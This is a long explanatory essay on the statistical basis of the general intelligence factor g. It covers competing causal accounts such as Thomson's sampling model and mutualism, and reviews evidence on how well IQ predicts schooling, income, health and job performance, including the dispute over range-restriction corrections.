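Shalizi's main objection is that any set of positive correlations produces a general factor, whatever caused the correlations. Suppose someone looks for the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from person to person, keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. If two positively correlated tests have weights of opposite sign, their contributions partly cancel, so making all the weights positive increases the variation. The best weights are therefore all positive, and every test correlates positively with the sum. Factor analysis uses a slightly adjusted table of correlations, but the same reasoning applies. Shalizi also cites a 2004 proof by Wim Krijnen that positive correlations are enough to put a single factor at the top of a hierarchy.

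The size of the factor depends on how strongly the tests correlate, which the algebra doesn't determine. Researchers describe this size by the share of variance (the square of the standard deviation) that the factor accounts for. For a single test, the share is the square of the test's loading, so a loading of 0.6 means 36%. For ten tests, the best weighted sum accounts for 19% of the variance in their scores if every pair correlates at 0.1, and 55% if every pair correlates at 0.5.

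Shalizi ran a simulation to show that even a large factor is unremarkable. He drew random correlations between 0 and 1 for five imaginary tests, discarding mathematically impossible combinations. He then generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people and found the single factor that best accounted for the correlations. Over 1,000 repetitions, this factor described 47% of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The average was 43% with six tests, and 29% with five tests and correlations limited to between 0 and 0.5.

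Shalizi's simulation produced a large general factor because his procedure made every correlation positive and many of them large. Random test scores would not produce one, since tests of five unrelated skills would have correlations close to zero. The simulation is enough to support his argument that the size of the factor restates the size of the correlations and is no extra evidence for a single ability. But it doesn't explain why real scores correlate at all.

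One factor did not describe his imaginary tests well either. In his first run, it accounted for 56% of the variance, but its loadings implied a correlation of 0.52 between two tests that correlated at 0.24. A standard statistical test overwhelmingly rejected the hypothesis that one factor was enough. A factor can therefore account for over half the variance and still be a bad model of the correlations.

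### Do test makers create the correlations?

Shalizi also argues that intelligence tests correlate because psychologists design them to. If they accept a new test only when it correlates with established ones, the general factor will look strong whether or not mental abilities are actually correlated. In his first simulation, for example, dropping the test that fitted worst raised the share of variance the factor described from 56% to 68%.

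Shalizi himself accepts that almost any collection of tests of mental abilities, skills and knowledge gives positive correlations, especially among people with no special training in any of them. Test makers may strengthen the pattern by choosing tests that correlate, but on his own account their choices can't be the whole explanation.

*Is Psychometric g a Myth?* describes test batteries whose makers had no interest in g or were trying to avoid it. The 1989 edition of the Woodcock-Johnson grew out of the view that g is a statistical artefact. It gives an overall score, but its makers meant users to interpret the results as nine broad abilities. Yet all 29 tests correlate positively with one another, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.73. The makers of the Cognitive Assessment System didn't believe in g, so they set out to measure planning, attention and two ways of processing information.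 When other researchers analysed it together with a later edition of the Woodcock-Johnson, they found a large general factor in it that was statistically indistinguishable from the Woodcock-Johnson's.

The post's most interesting case is a set of 27 tasks based on the work of Jean Piaget, who studied the stages all children go through and had little interest in how children differ. In a sample of 150 children, all the tasks loaded positively on one factor, with loadings from 0.32 to 0.80. Task scores also correlated strongly with Wechsler IQ scores and school achievement. The researchers had deliberately included extra children with mild intellectual disability, which widens the range of ability and makes correlations larger.

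The size of a general factor depends partly on who takes the tests. When their abilities vary little, the correlations between tests are weaker. J. P. Guilford, who proposed as many as 160 separate abilities, reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of the correlations between varied tests were indistinguishable from zero. Most of his subjects were university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's. A later reanalysis that corrected for this and other distortions found only positive correlations, according to the post.

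The largest example in the post comes from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, where all 861 correlations among 42 tests from three batteries are positive. Many pairs came from different batteries, so no one had designed them to correlate with each other. Together, these cases are good evidence that the positive manifold is not just a product of test design.

Someone still has to decide which tests count as mental. In *Just one g* (2004), Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues analysed the same 42 tests and left out one of aesthetic judgement because they judged it not directly relevant to cognitive ability. The post similarly rejects Howard Gardner's "bodily-kinesthetic intelligence", the skill of athletes and dancers, as a redefinition of the word. Both exclusions may be sensible, but the positive manifold is a finding about abilities that psychologists already regard as cognitive, so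 it can't show where the boundary of intelligence should be.

### Do different tests find the same g?

If each battery of tests produced a different general factor, speaking of "general intelligence" as one thing would be misleading. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) report that Cattell and Horn argued against general intelligence mainly because they expected this result.

Even in Spearman's strict model, no one can calculate a person's g exactly. With ten tests and no random error, there are ten scores but eleven unknowns, which are g and a skill specific to each test. Someone who does well on every test could have a high g, or an average g and ten unusually high specific skills. Researchers therefore estimate g from a weighted sum of scores, and the estimate depends on which tests they chose.

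When researchers extract g from the same tests by several methods, the results typically correlate at between 0.93 and 0.999. Johnson and colleagues explain that this is close to a mathematical necessity, because any two sums of many positively correlated scores will nearly coincide if all the weights are positive. The agreement therefore doesn't settle the matter, and a real test needs batteries with different tasks.

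Johnson and colleagues analysed results on three such batteries from 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and their spouses and other relatives. One battery emphasises inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, and another emphasises nonverbal reasoning and patterns. The third, the Wechsler adult scale, is more balanced and generally asks people to answer in their own words. The researchers fitted a separate hierarchy to each battery, with its own broad abilities and its own general factor, g. They then estimated the correlations between the three general factors at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

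These figures describe latent variables, from which the statistical model has removed random error and the narrower abilities. People's actual scores agree less well. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* puts the typical correlation between full-scale scores on different IQ tests at about 0.8. With that correlation, the difference between a person's scores on two tests has a standard deviation of 9.5 points, so gaps of 10 points are common.

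Johnson and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Still just 1 g* (2008) with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which had many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. Most of the general factors again correlated at 0.95 or more. The exception was the Cattell Culture Fair Test, whose four reasoning tasks are very similar in design. Correlations involving its general factor went as low as 0.77. A battery seems to need varied tasks to yield the same g as the others. Carroll had similarly concluded from his survey that the tests in a battery influence its general factor.

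This evidence partly answers Turkheimer's comparison with longitude. The prime meridian could have run through any city, but broad test batteries made by people with different theories yield almost the same general factor. This suggests that the direction in which scores vary most reflects the people tested rather than the test maker's choices. It doesn't show that this direction is a single ability, since batteries that each sample many separate abilities might also agree.

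### How much does one number cover?

Estimates of how much g accounts for differ partly because some are shares of the total variance in test scores and others are shares of only the variance that the tests have in common. In the example of the verbal and spatial tests, g accounted for 32% of each test's variance, the narrower factor accounted for another 32%, and the remaining 36% was specific to the test or due to error. So g accounted for about a third of the total variance but half of the shared variance. In Carroll's analysis of the Woodcock-Johnson battery, g accounted for 59% of the shared variance and the nine other factors accounted for 41%. g's share of the total variance would be smaller.

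Shalizi estimates that g accounts for between a quarter and two thirds of total variance, and usually around a third. Johnson and colleagues suggest "perhaps half" as a reasonable generalization about mental ability, but the average of their 42 squared test loadings is 38%. The lowest loading is 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots, where g accounts for about 10% of the variance. The highest is 0.85, for working out relationships in a family tree, where it accounts for 72%.

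Some of the variation in test scores that g doesn't explain reflects narrower abilities rather than error. When Johnson and colleagues left out the broad abilities and kept only one general factor for each battery, the model fitted the data clearly worse. They also found that tests of memory span, processing speed, number and vocabulary had more in common across batteries than g could explain. They warn against treating these narrower abilities as noise, because tests can measure them about as reliably as g.

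At a loading of 0.6, which is typical of these tests, the scores of people with the same g would still vary 80% as much as those of people in general. A total score measures g better, because specific strengths and weaknesses partly average out. If ten tests each have a loading of 0.6 and share nothing except g, their total correlates with g at 0.92. The same total would correlate at only about 0.55 with a new test of the same kind, so it can summarise what the ten tests have in common well and still leave a lot of uncertainty about how someone will do on an eleventh.

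## Is there one cause behind the general factor?

Researchers can easily find a general factor (g) in test scores, but it is much less clear what it corresponds to in people's heads. Statistical g is a weighted sum of scores that summarises how they vary together. Causal g would be a property of a person, such as the speed of their brain, that affects their score on every test.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between a common cause and a summary with thermometers and economic indices. If someone reads several cheap thermometers in many places, the readings correlate because one real quantity, temperature, causes them all. An economic index also summarises many related figures, but it doesn't cause any of them. Test scores could be like the thermometer readings or like the figures in the index,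 and the correlations look much the same either way.

### A common cause

The simplest explanation is that a single property of the brain affects all mental work. Arthur Jensen, the best-known modern defender of g, suggested that this property is the brain's overall speed or efficiency. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* quotes his analogy of two electric motors that run off the same battery. The motors have no parts in common, but both slow down as the battery runs low.

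Defenders of this view often point to heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Gottfredson, in *g Theory*, reports that people's genes and their general ability correlate at 0.9 by late middle age, which implies a heritability of about 0.8. Shalizi, in *g, a Statistical Myth*, favors an estimate of 0.34 for IQ. But even a high heritability wouldn't show that g is one thing. Shalizi points out that height has a heritability of about 0.8 and the level of certain fats in the blood about 0.5. Adding the two together would produce a number that is heritable but meaningless.

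Genetic correlations, which measure how much the genetic influences on two traits overlap, are better evidence. If two tests each have a heritability of 0.5 and a genetic correlation of 1, shared genes alone will make their scores correlate at 0.5. If the genetic correlation is 0, genes add nothing to the correlation between the scores, however heritable each test is. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* quotes a 2004 review by Robert Plomin and Frank Spinath, who found that genetic correlations between different mental abilities are consistently close to 1. They inferred that abilities overlap largely because of genes and differ largely because of environment.

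This is what we would expect if genes acted on a single property of the brain, but it doesn't identify the property or prove that there is only one. According to Gottfredson, no single genetic variant has more than a tiny influence on g. One variant might affect how nerve cells conduct signals and another how they connect, and both could still affect every ability.

Brain research hasn't found a single property that explains g either. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* describes the correlations of g with brain size, grey and white matter volume, and nerve conduction speed as small to moderate. Even a correlation of 0.3 would account for only 9% of the variance in g. Gottfredson reports that virtually all differences in brain structure and function correlate with general ability to some extent, and concludes that g is an emergent property of the whole brain. Her view differs considerably from Jensen's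 battery analogy. The common-cause account therefore has strong support from genetics but still lacks a known mechanism.

### Thomson's many small abilities

In 1914 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can produce a general factor without any general ability. Suppose the mind has a very large number, n, of small abilities that are independent and have equal variance. A test score is the sum of the abilities the test uses. One test uses a random fraction p of the n abilities, and another uses a random fraction q.

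The variance of a sum of independent abilities is proportional to how many there are, so the variances of the two scores are pn and qn. The scores vary together only through the abilities that both tests use, and on average there are pqn of these. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two variances gives the expected correlation:

r = pqn / √(pn × qn) = √(pq)

If there are 10,000 abilities and the two tests use fractions of 0.64 and 0.36 of them, the tests use 6,400 and 3,600 abilities and share about 2,304. Their expected correlation is 2,304 / √(6,400 × 3,600), or 0.48. In Spearman's model, two tests with g loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 also correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

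The two models agree because √(pq) is √p times √q, so the square root of each fraction acts as a loading. Four tests that draw on 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of the abilities have the same expected correlations as four tests with g loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. They would also pass Spearman's check that certain products of correlations are equal. With enough small abilities, testing more people wouldn't help distinguish the models, because it would only estimate the same correlations more precisely.

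Shalizi simulated a version of this model with 2,766 independent abilities and 11 tests, each of which used between 232 and 882 of the abilities. Only three abilities were used in all 11 tests. In the first run, with scores for 1,000 simulated people, a single factor accounted for 48% of the variance, though the average over 1,000 repetitions was 29%. A standard statistical check on the first run gave no reason to reject a one-factor model. Shalizi notes that the model is too successful in this respect, because real intelligence tests fail that check.

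*Is Psychometric g a Myth?* replies that sampling would explain g rather than refute it. Height is a sum of the lengths of many bones, and people still differ in height. The algebra supports this point. In Thomson's model, a person's total across all n abilities correlates with a test at √p, exactly as g would. People do differ in this total, but it doesn't produce the separate abilities, just as a person's height doesn't make their shin bones long.

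Jensen had more specific objections. Abstract pattern puzzles with very little content have some of the highest g loadings, although such narrow tests should draw on few abilities. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to need many of the same abilities, yet they correlate less with each other than vocabulary does with copying patterns in blocks. Thomson's model can accommodate any such result by assuming more or less overlap, but that explains nothing unless someone can measure the overlap independently. In their 2017 review, van der Maas and colleagues doubt whether the findings behind these objections are robust.

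### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, start from childhood development. Better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, for instance, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They call this mutual help mutualism, and they took their equation from ecology, where biologists use it for species that benefit one another:

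dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. The first term describes growth without help from other abilities. The constant aᵢ sets the pace, and growth slows to a stop as the ability approaches Kᵢ, a limit that depends on the person's genes and environment. The second term adds help from every other ability j. The weight Mᵢⱼ measures how strongly ability j helps ability i, and the help increases with the level of j. In the basic model, these weights are the same for everyone, but the limits differ from person to person.

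Each ability stops growing when it equals its own limit plus the help it gets from the others: xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. Suppose vocabulary and reasoning help each other with a weight of 0.5. Ben has a limit of 6 for both, and both settle at 12, because 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12. Ann has the same limit for reasoning but a limit of 9 for vocabulary. Her vocabulary settles at 16 (9 + 0.5 × 14) and her reasoning at 14 (6 + 0.5 × 16). Ann ends up better at reasoning than Ben only because her stronger vocabulary helped it grow more. If the two limits are uncorrelated and vary equally across a population, the abilities will correlate at 0.8.

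Much weaker help is enough when there are many abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, unrelated limits and weights of 0.05 for the help between abilities. The adult abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. When they set the weights to zero, the correlations disappeared. When they then made the limits correlate at 0.5, which amounts to a common cause, the results were almost the same as in the first simulation.

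The result holds even when abilities don't all help one another equally. The correlations stayed mostly positive even when roughly a fifth of the weights were negative, so that some abilities hindered others. When the researchers put the abilities into four groups, with abilities helping one another strongly within groups and weakly between them, they got four correlated factors with a general factor above them, like the hierarchies psychologists find in real scores.

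People whose limits are higher on average do better in general, so this model also has an equivalent of g. But one person may have a high average because of memory and another because of language, and nothing in the brain has to be the same in both people.

### Processes that tests share

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. It revises Thomson's model by saying more about what the small abilities are and how they combine. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* states the theory's central claim that each test item needs several mental processes, but no process is needed by every item on every test.

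Some of the processes are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which control attention and are useful for many kinds of material. Thomson had assumed that tests draw on all abilities equally. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that, in process overlap theory, tests draw on executive processes more often than on specific ones. This would account for the high g loadings of abstract puzzles, which have little content but demand a lot of attention.

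The theory also combines processes differently from Thomson's model, in which a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another because the score is a sum. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway allow this among processes specific to the same kind of material, but not among executive processes. One simple way to represent executive processes is to multiply their chances of success. If a puzzle requires both keeping a rule in mind and ignoring a distracting pattern, someone who manages the first 50% of the time and the second 90% of the time will solve it 45% of the time. Even perfect resistance to distraction would only raise this to 50%. A weak executive process can therefore limit a person's scores on many different tests.

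Kovacs and Conway see g as an index of these overlapping processes. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring et al., 2019), which Kovacs and Conway co-wrote, contrasts this with the view that g is a psychological attribute.

### Evidence that could separate them

Researchers can't decide between these accounts from correlations measured at one point in time, so they have to look at how abilities change. The accounts differ most clearly on whether one ability helps another to grow, and on what happens when an adult loses an ability.

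| Account | Does one ability help another grow? | Damage to one ability in an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Not required | Can leave other abilities intact |
| Thomson's sampling | Not required | Lowers scores on every test that shares the lost abilities |
| Mutualism | Yes, in both directions | Can leave other abilities intact |
| Process overlap | Not required | Spreads widely if it affects an executive process |

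The most direct test of mutualism is to measure two abilities twice and see whether people who start ahead in one gain more in the other. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and pattern puzzles, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People with a vocabulary score one standard deviation higher gained about 0.20 standard deviations more in reasoning, after allowing for their first reasoning score. The corresponding figure for the effect of reasoning on vocabulary gains was 0.14. These effects are modest, accounting for 4% and 2% of the differences in gains.

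They then compared three models of the data. In the first, a single g produced both scores. In the second, based on investment theory, reasoning helped vocabulary but not the reverse. In the third, each helped the other. The third model fitted best, with a relative likelihood about 20 million times that of either alternative, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. But the comparison covers only these three models, and two tests are very few for measuring g.

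Measurement error could also have produced some of this pattern, as in the studies of higher education, because people with larger vocabularies may already have been slightly better at reasoning than their first score showed. Schooling or family background could also have raised both abilities, since the researchers didn't assign anyone to improve their vocabulary. Kievit and colleagues suggest that vocabulary could improve reasoning indirectly, if teachers notice a pupil's large vocabulary and put the pupil in harder classes. They think a general factor and mutual help most likely operate together.

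Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, replicated the pattern in 227 younger children, aged 6 to 8, whom they tested three times. They also showed by simulation that data of this size could have favoured a rival model if it had been true. The third round of tests is an improvement, since *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* criticises research in this area for often relying on two. On balance, these results are fairly good evidence that a common cause doesn't fully explain the general factor, but they don't show that there is no common cause.

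Genetic correlations are evidence against the basic mutualism model. In that model, the limits on different abilities are unrelated, and genes affect abilities only through those limits. The genetic correlation between two adult abilities should then be about the same as their ordinary correlation, which was 0.5 in the simulation. Plomin and Spinath report genetic correlations close to 1. Random error lowers ordinary correlations between tests but not genetic ones, so it could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

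Tests with higher g loadings tend to be more heritable, which poses a similar problem. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by assuming that the genetic influences on different limits were slightly correlated, at between 0.01 and 0.09. They admit that correlated limits undermine the idea behind the model, although with correlations this weak, mutual help would still account for most of the general factor.

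Changes over childhood have been less informative than researchers hoped. A 1949 study by Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between children's scores in their first three years and their scores at 18. The mutualism model predicts this, because the level at which abilities settle doesn't depend on where they started or how fast they grew. But van der Maas and colleagues found that early scores also became steadily better predictors in their common-cause simulation. Gilles Gignac objected to mutualism on the grounds that g is already stable from about age three, before mutual help should have had much time to work. His objection isn't decisive either, because with slightly stronger help (weights of 0.065) the simulated correlations reached full strength before average ability had begun to rise.

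The evidence on training seems at first to support a common cause. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* cites a 2013 review by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme, who found that training working memory, the ability to hold and use information for short periods, gives short-term gains on similar tasks but none in other abilities. It also cites an analysis in which the gains from retaking IQ tests were smallest on the tests with the highest g loadings. Gottfredson sees no compelling evidence that any educational, nutritional, medical or brain-training programme has raised anyone's maximum level of g.

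However, the rival accounts also predict little transfer. In Thomson's model, practice improves a few abilities out of thousands. In the mutualism simulation with 16 abilities, permanently raising one ability's limit by a point would increase that ability by about 1.14 points and each of the others by only 0.19. A course that improved an ability without changing its limit would have no lasting effect, because the ability would drift back to its old level. A failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence for choosing between the accounts. Later gains in untrained abilities, caused by training one ability, would be much better evidence for mutualism.

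Brain damage is a problem mainly for Thomson's model. If one test uses 64% of the 10,000 abilities and the other uses 36%, as in the earlier example, an injury that destroyed half of the abilities used by the first test would also destroy about 32% of those used by the second. Yet Jensen pointed to patients who lose one ability and keep others that normally correlate highly with it. The common-cause account allows for these patients because Jensen's motors can fail separately. Mutualism also allows for them, because abilities that helped each other grow in childhood needn't depend on each other in an adult. Process overlap theory can explain such cases if the damage affects a process specific to one kind of material.

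According to process overlap theory, tests should correlate more strongly among low scorers than among high scorers, because weak executive processes hold people back on many tests at once. Some researchers have found this, but van der Maas and colleagues report that others have not replicated it consistently. Their own model can also produce such differences, so even a firm result might not favor process overlap theory over theirs.

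No one has found a single property of the brain that accounts for g, and the studies of vocabulary and reasoning suggest that growth in one ability promotes growth in others. The genetic evidence makes it unlikely that abilities start out unrelated. A combination of shared genetic influences and mutual reinforcement between abilities fits these findings better than either does alone. Different tests almost certainly also draw on some of the same mental processes.

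### If g is only an index

Van der Maas and colleagues don't object to using g for prediction, as long as nobody assumes that it is a single capacity. A forecast needs only a stable relation between the index and the outcome. But someone trying to change g can't tell from the index what to change.

Whether g is a cause affects how we interpret research on schooling. Schooling raises IQ scores, but *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* finds no direct effect of education on g in statistical models. If g is a cause, this suggests that schooling doesn't change it. If g only reflects how narrower abilities influence one another, those abilities are all that schooling could have changed.

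In the two-ability example, suppose one programme raises Ben's vocabulary limit from 6 to 9, and another does the same for his reasoning limit. Both raise his average ability from 12 to 15, but the first leaves him with 16 in vocabulary and 14 in reasoning, and the second with 14 and 16. "Raising g by three points" describes both programmes, although they would affect his performance on an essay or a geometry exam differently.

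A high g loading doesn't show that an ability is a good target for teaching. In separate simulations, van der Maas and colleagues modeled an ability that strongly helped all the others and an ability that the others strongly helped. Each had the highest g loading in its simulation, but only the first would have been a good target for teaching. Kievit and colleagues recommend looking for the abilities with the strongest effects on later growth. They cite a study in which vocabulary predicted later gains in reading comprehension, but not the reverse.

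## What does IQ predict, and what does it leave out?

Regardless of what g turns out to be, an IQ score can be useful for forecasting. Psychologists judge this by a test's predictive validity, which is its correlation with a later outcome such as a school grade or a supervisor's rating. IQ predicts a wide range of outcomes to some degree, but most of the correlations are low enough that many people do much better or worse than would be expected from their scores.

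### School, income and health

IQ predicts school performance better than any other outcome, which is what Binet designed his test to do. Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and School Grades*, combined 240 samples totalling about 105,000 pupils and estimated a correlation of 0.54, after correcting for measurement error and for samples with a narrow range of ability. Strenze (2007), in *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success*, reviewed studies that followed people over time and found a similar correlation, 0.56, with the level of education they reached. These results are partly circular, because school exams and IQ tests test similar skills.

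The figures for income vary much more. The Institute for Family Studies' *Can Intelligence Predict Income?* reports a correlation of 0.46 between income and scores on the AFQT, a test for American military recruits. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship*, followed 5,858 Britons born in 1970 and found a correlation of 0.21 between ability at age 10 and household income at 46. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* compares two American cohorts at age 29 and finds that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 8% more income in the older cohort and 34% more in the younger one. Stewart-Williams, in *Why Two People with the Same IQ*, describes research in which IQ predicted earnings better as people got older.

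Even the highest of these correlations leaves a lot of uncertainty. A correlation of 0.46 means that scores account for 21% of the variance in income, so knowing someone's score reduces the typical error in an income forecast by about 11%. The Institute for Family Studies misreads this measure when it suggests that accounting for half the variance would mean predicting someone's income half the time.

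In *The impact of IQ on wealth, income and financial distress*, Zagorsky (2007) found that each additional IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year among American baby boomers, but found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth. Gladstone and Barrett found a correlation between IQ and savings, but it was only 0.13.

Much of the link between IQ and economic success seems to run through schooling. Hauser (2010), in *Causes and Consequences of Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Course*, concludes that nearly all of it does. The comparison of American cohorts supports this for the older cohort, in which ability had no remaining effect on income among people with the same education and family background. In the younger cohort, it still had some effect. Ability still matters because it helps people get the schooling, but a high score seems to be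 worth less to someone who leaves school early. McGue (2022) reports that the benefits of college for income and occupational status were about as large for people with low-average IQs as for others.

Borghans (2016) finds that grades and achievement tests generally predict life outcomes better than purer measures of intelligence, because they also reflect personality. A pupil who gets good grades has usually attended class and done the homework. Personality also affects IQ scores, though less, so some of their predictive power may come from effort.

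People who score higher in youth also tend to live longer. Calvin and colleagues (2011), in *Intelligence in Youth and All-Cause Mortality*, combined 16 studies of about 1.1 million people and found that those who scored one standard deviation higher had a 24% lower risk of dying during the study. If 10 in 100 people with an IQ of 100 died over some period, about 8 in 100 people with an IQ of 115 would be expected to die. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, cite research linking ability in adolescence to more exercise and less drinking and smoking. According to *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, much of the difference in mortality seems to come from education and social position.

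### Why 0.51 became 0.31 for job performance

For about two decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between mental test scores and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reduced it to 0.31. Most of the difference comes from a statistical correction, not from new evidence about workers.

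Both figures start with the correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings, and both include a correction for unreliable ratings. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, which weakens the correlation. Researchers correct for this by dividing the raw correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.6, a raw correlation of 0.24 becomes 0.24 / √0.6, or 0.31.

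The dispute is about a second correction, for range restriction. Researchers can rate only the people employers hired. If employers hired only high scorers, scores would vary less among workers than among all applicants, and the correlation between scores and ratings would be lower. The correction estimates the correlation among all applicants, but to calculate it researchers need to know how much the applicants' scores varied.

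| | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average raw correlation | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| After correcting for unreliable ratings | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| After correcting for range restriction | 0.51 | No correction made |

How much the range of test scores narrows depends on how employers choose their workers. If they hire the top half of applicants on the test itself, the standard deviation of the workers' scores is 60% of the applicants'. If they hire the top half on an interview that correlates with the test at 0.5, it is 92%.

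The 0.51 came from 515 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test used by the US Employment Service. In about 80% of these studies, the people tested already had the job, and in the others employers didn't see the scores, so nobody was hired on the basis of this test. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled workers from many jobs as a substitute and calculated that the standard deviation of test scores among workers was 67% of that among applicants. Sackett and colleagues show that this could only happen if employers had already selected very strictly on something that correlated with the test at about 0.9. In 264 later studies of the same test, the corresponding figure was 94%.

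Two other reviews, of European and British studies, had based their corrections partly on studies in which employers had chosen people by their test scores. They applied these corrections to every study, even though around 80% of the studies had tested existing workers. Sackett and colleagues admit that they had used such corrections themselves and taught them to their students. Their figure of 0.31 is an average over four sets of studies with nearly 89,000 people.

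*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) replies that a lack of data on applicants doesn't show that the range is unrestricted. It cites earlier work in which the standard deviation of ability scores among workers averaged around 70% of that among applicants. It also cites older reviews in which studies of applicants and of existing workers gave similar raw correlations, as one would expect if restriction were similar in both. It proposes estimating the variation among applicants from national norms, reduced by about 10% because people who apply for the same job are more alike than the whole workforce.

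The size of the correction depends heavily on this percentage. If the standard deviation among workers is 90% of that among applicants, and the test has a reliability of 0.8, then 0.31 becomes 0.34 or 0.36, depending on the formula. If it is 70%, 0.31 becomes somewhere between 0.42 and 0.53. Sackett and colleagues call their approach conservative, and 0.31 is probably somewhat too low. But their objection to Hunter's calculation is convincing, and Oh and colleagues don't defend his use of unadjusted data on workers. In the revised figures, the best predictor of job performance, at 0.42, is a structured interview, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions.

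### What a correlation means for one person

Suppose test scores and job performance both follow normal curves and correlate at 0.31. If an employer picks two applicants at random, the one with the higher score will be the better worker about 60% of the time, or about 67% if the correlation is 0.51, the older estimate. An employer who relies on the test to choose between two people will therefore often choose the worse worker.

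The same test is more useful to an employer who hires many people. If a large firm hires the top tenth of applicants by score, their average performance should be about 0.54 standard deviations above the average applicant's. Many of these hires would disappoint, but the firm would still do much better than if it had hired at random.

These two perspectives explain much of the argument over whether IQ's correlations are large. In *Curveball*, the palaeontologist Gould (1994) reviewed *The Bell Curve*, in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that intelligence largely determines social class in America. Gould complained that most of the book's correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4, and that IQ and family background together usually accounted for less than 10% of the variance in outcomes such as unemployment. Herrnstein and Murray had conceded that an IQ score cannot predict what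 a given person will do, but argued that groups with different average scores still behave very differently.

The blog post *What does it mean to have a low R-squared?* draws on a textbook by Hunter and Schmidt to argue against squaring correlations to describe their size. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variance, but a firm's gain from hiring by test score is proportional to the correlation, not to its square. Gould's figures are therefore useful for judging how uncertain a forecast about one person is, but not how much an employer gains from using the test.

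### Does a higher score stop mattering?

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, has made the best-known recent attack on IQ. He argues that tests can identify people with serious difficulties but reveal little about anyone else, and that high scores predict outcomes less well. In *IQ is largely a pseudoscientific swindle (Argument Closed)*, he adds that correlation is misleading when the relation between two things isn't a straight line.

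The mathematical point is correct. A correlation for the whole population doesn't show whether IQ predicts performance equally well at every level. Suppose IQ completely determined performance for everyone below average and made no difference for anyone above it. The overall correlation would be 0.86, although the score would be useless for comparing people in the upper half. If we added a realistic amount of luck, the overall correlation could be 0.30, with 0.36 in the lower half and zero in the upper half. A straight-line relation with the same overall correlation would give about 0.19 in each half.

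Researchers can find out by checking whether a curve predicts better than a straight line. In the example where IQ matters only below average, adding a squared term would raise the share of variance explained from 9% to about 12%. Brown and colleagues made this comparison with 48,558 people in four representative American and British studies, the earliest begun in 1957. Allowing for a curve added an average of only 0.1 percentage points. Some outcomes barely depended on IQ, so a curve could add little to their prediction, but Brown and colleagues found no score above which more ability stopped helping. Gladstone and Barrett cite a review in which only 5 or 6% of job performance studies found a nonlinear relation.

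Taleb replies that this research confirms his view, because IQ explained almost none of the variation in education, occupation or income. This is a different objection, since it concerns the size of the relation rather than its shape. It is also overstated. In Brown and colleagues' study, IQ accounted for between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variance, depending on the outcome, and the highest figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

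Some outcomes follow a curve. In Gladstone and Barrett's study, people with low ability and people with high ability both tended to have less debt than those in between. Taleb's claim about unpredictability at the top is also harder to dismiss, because a relationship can be a straight line on average even as the prediction errors grow. The people in Gladstone and Barrett's study had average savings of £36,927, but half of them had £6,000 or less. When a few large fortunes raise the average this much, any forecast of one person's wealth will be poor.

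Ordinary IQ tests also become less informative at the top. Gottfredson notes that their designers aim to distinguish best between people with scores of 70 to 130. She recommends harder tests, such as the SAT, an American university entrance exam, for identifying the extremely gifted. If an outcome stopped rising with IQ scores above 130, the cause could be the test's limits rather than ability itself. Wai, Brown and Chabris (2018), in *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research*, consider the SAT a reasonably good substitute for a measure of g.

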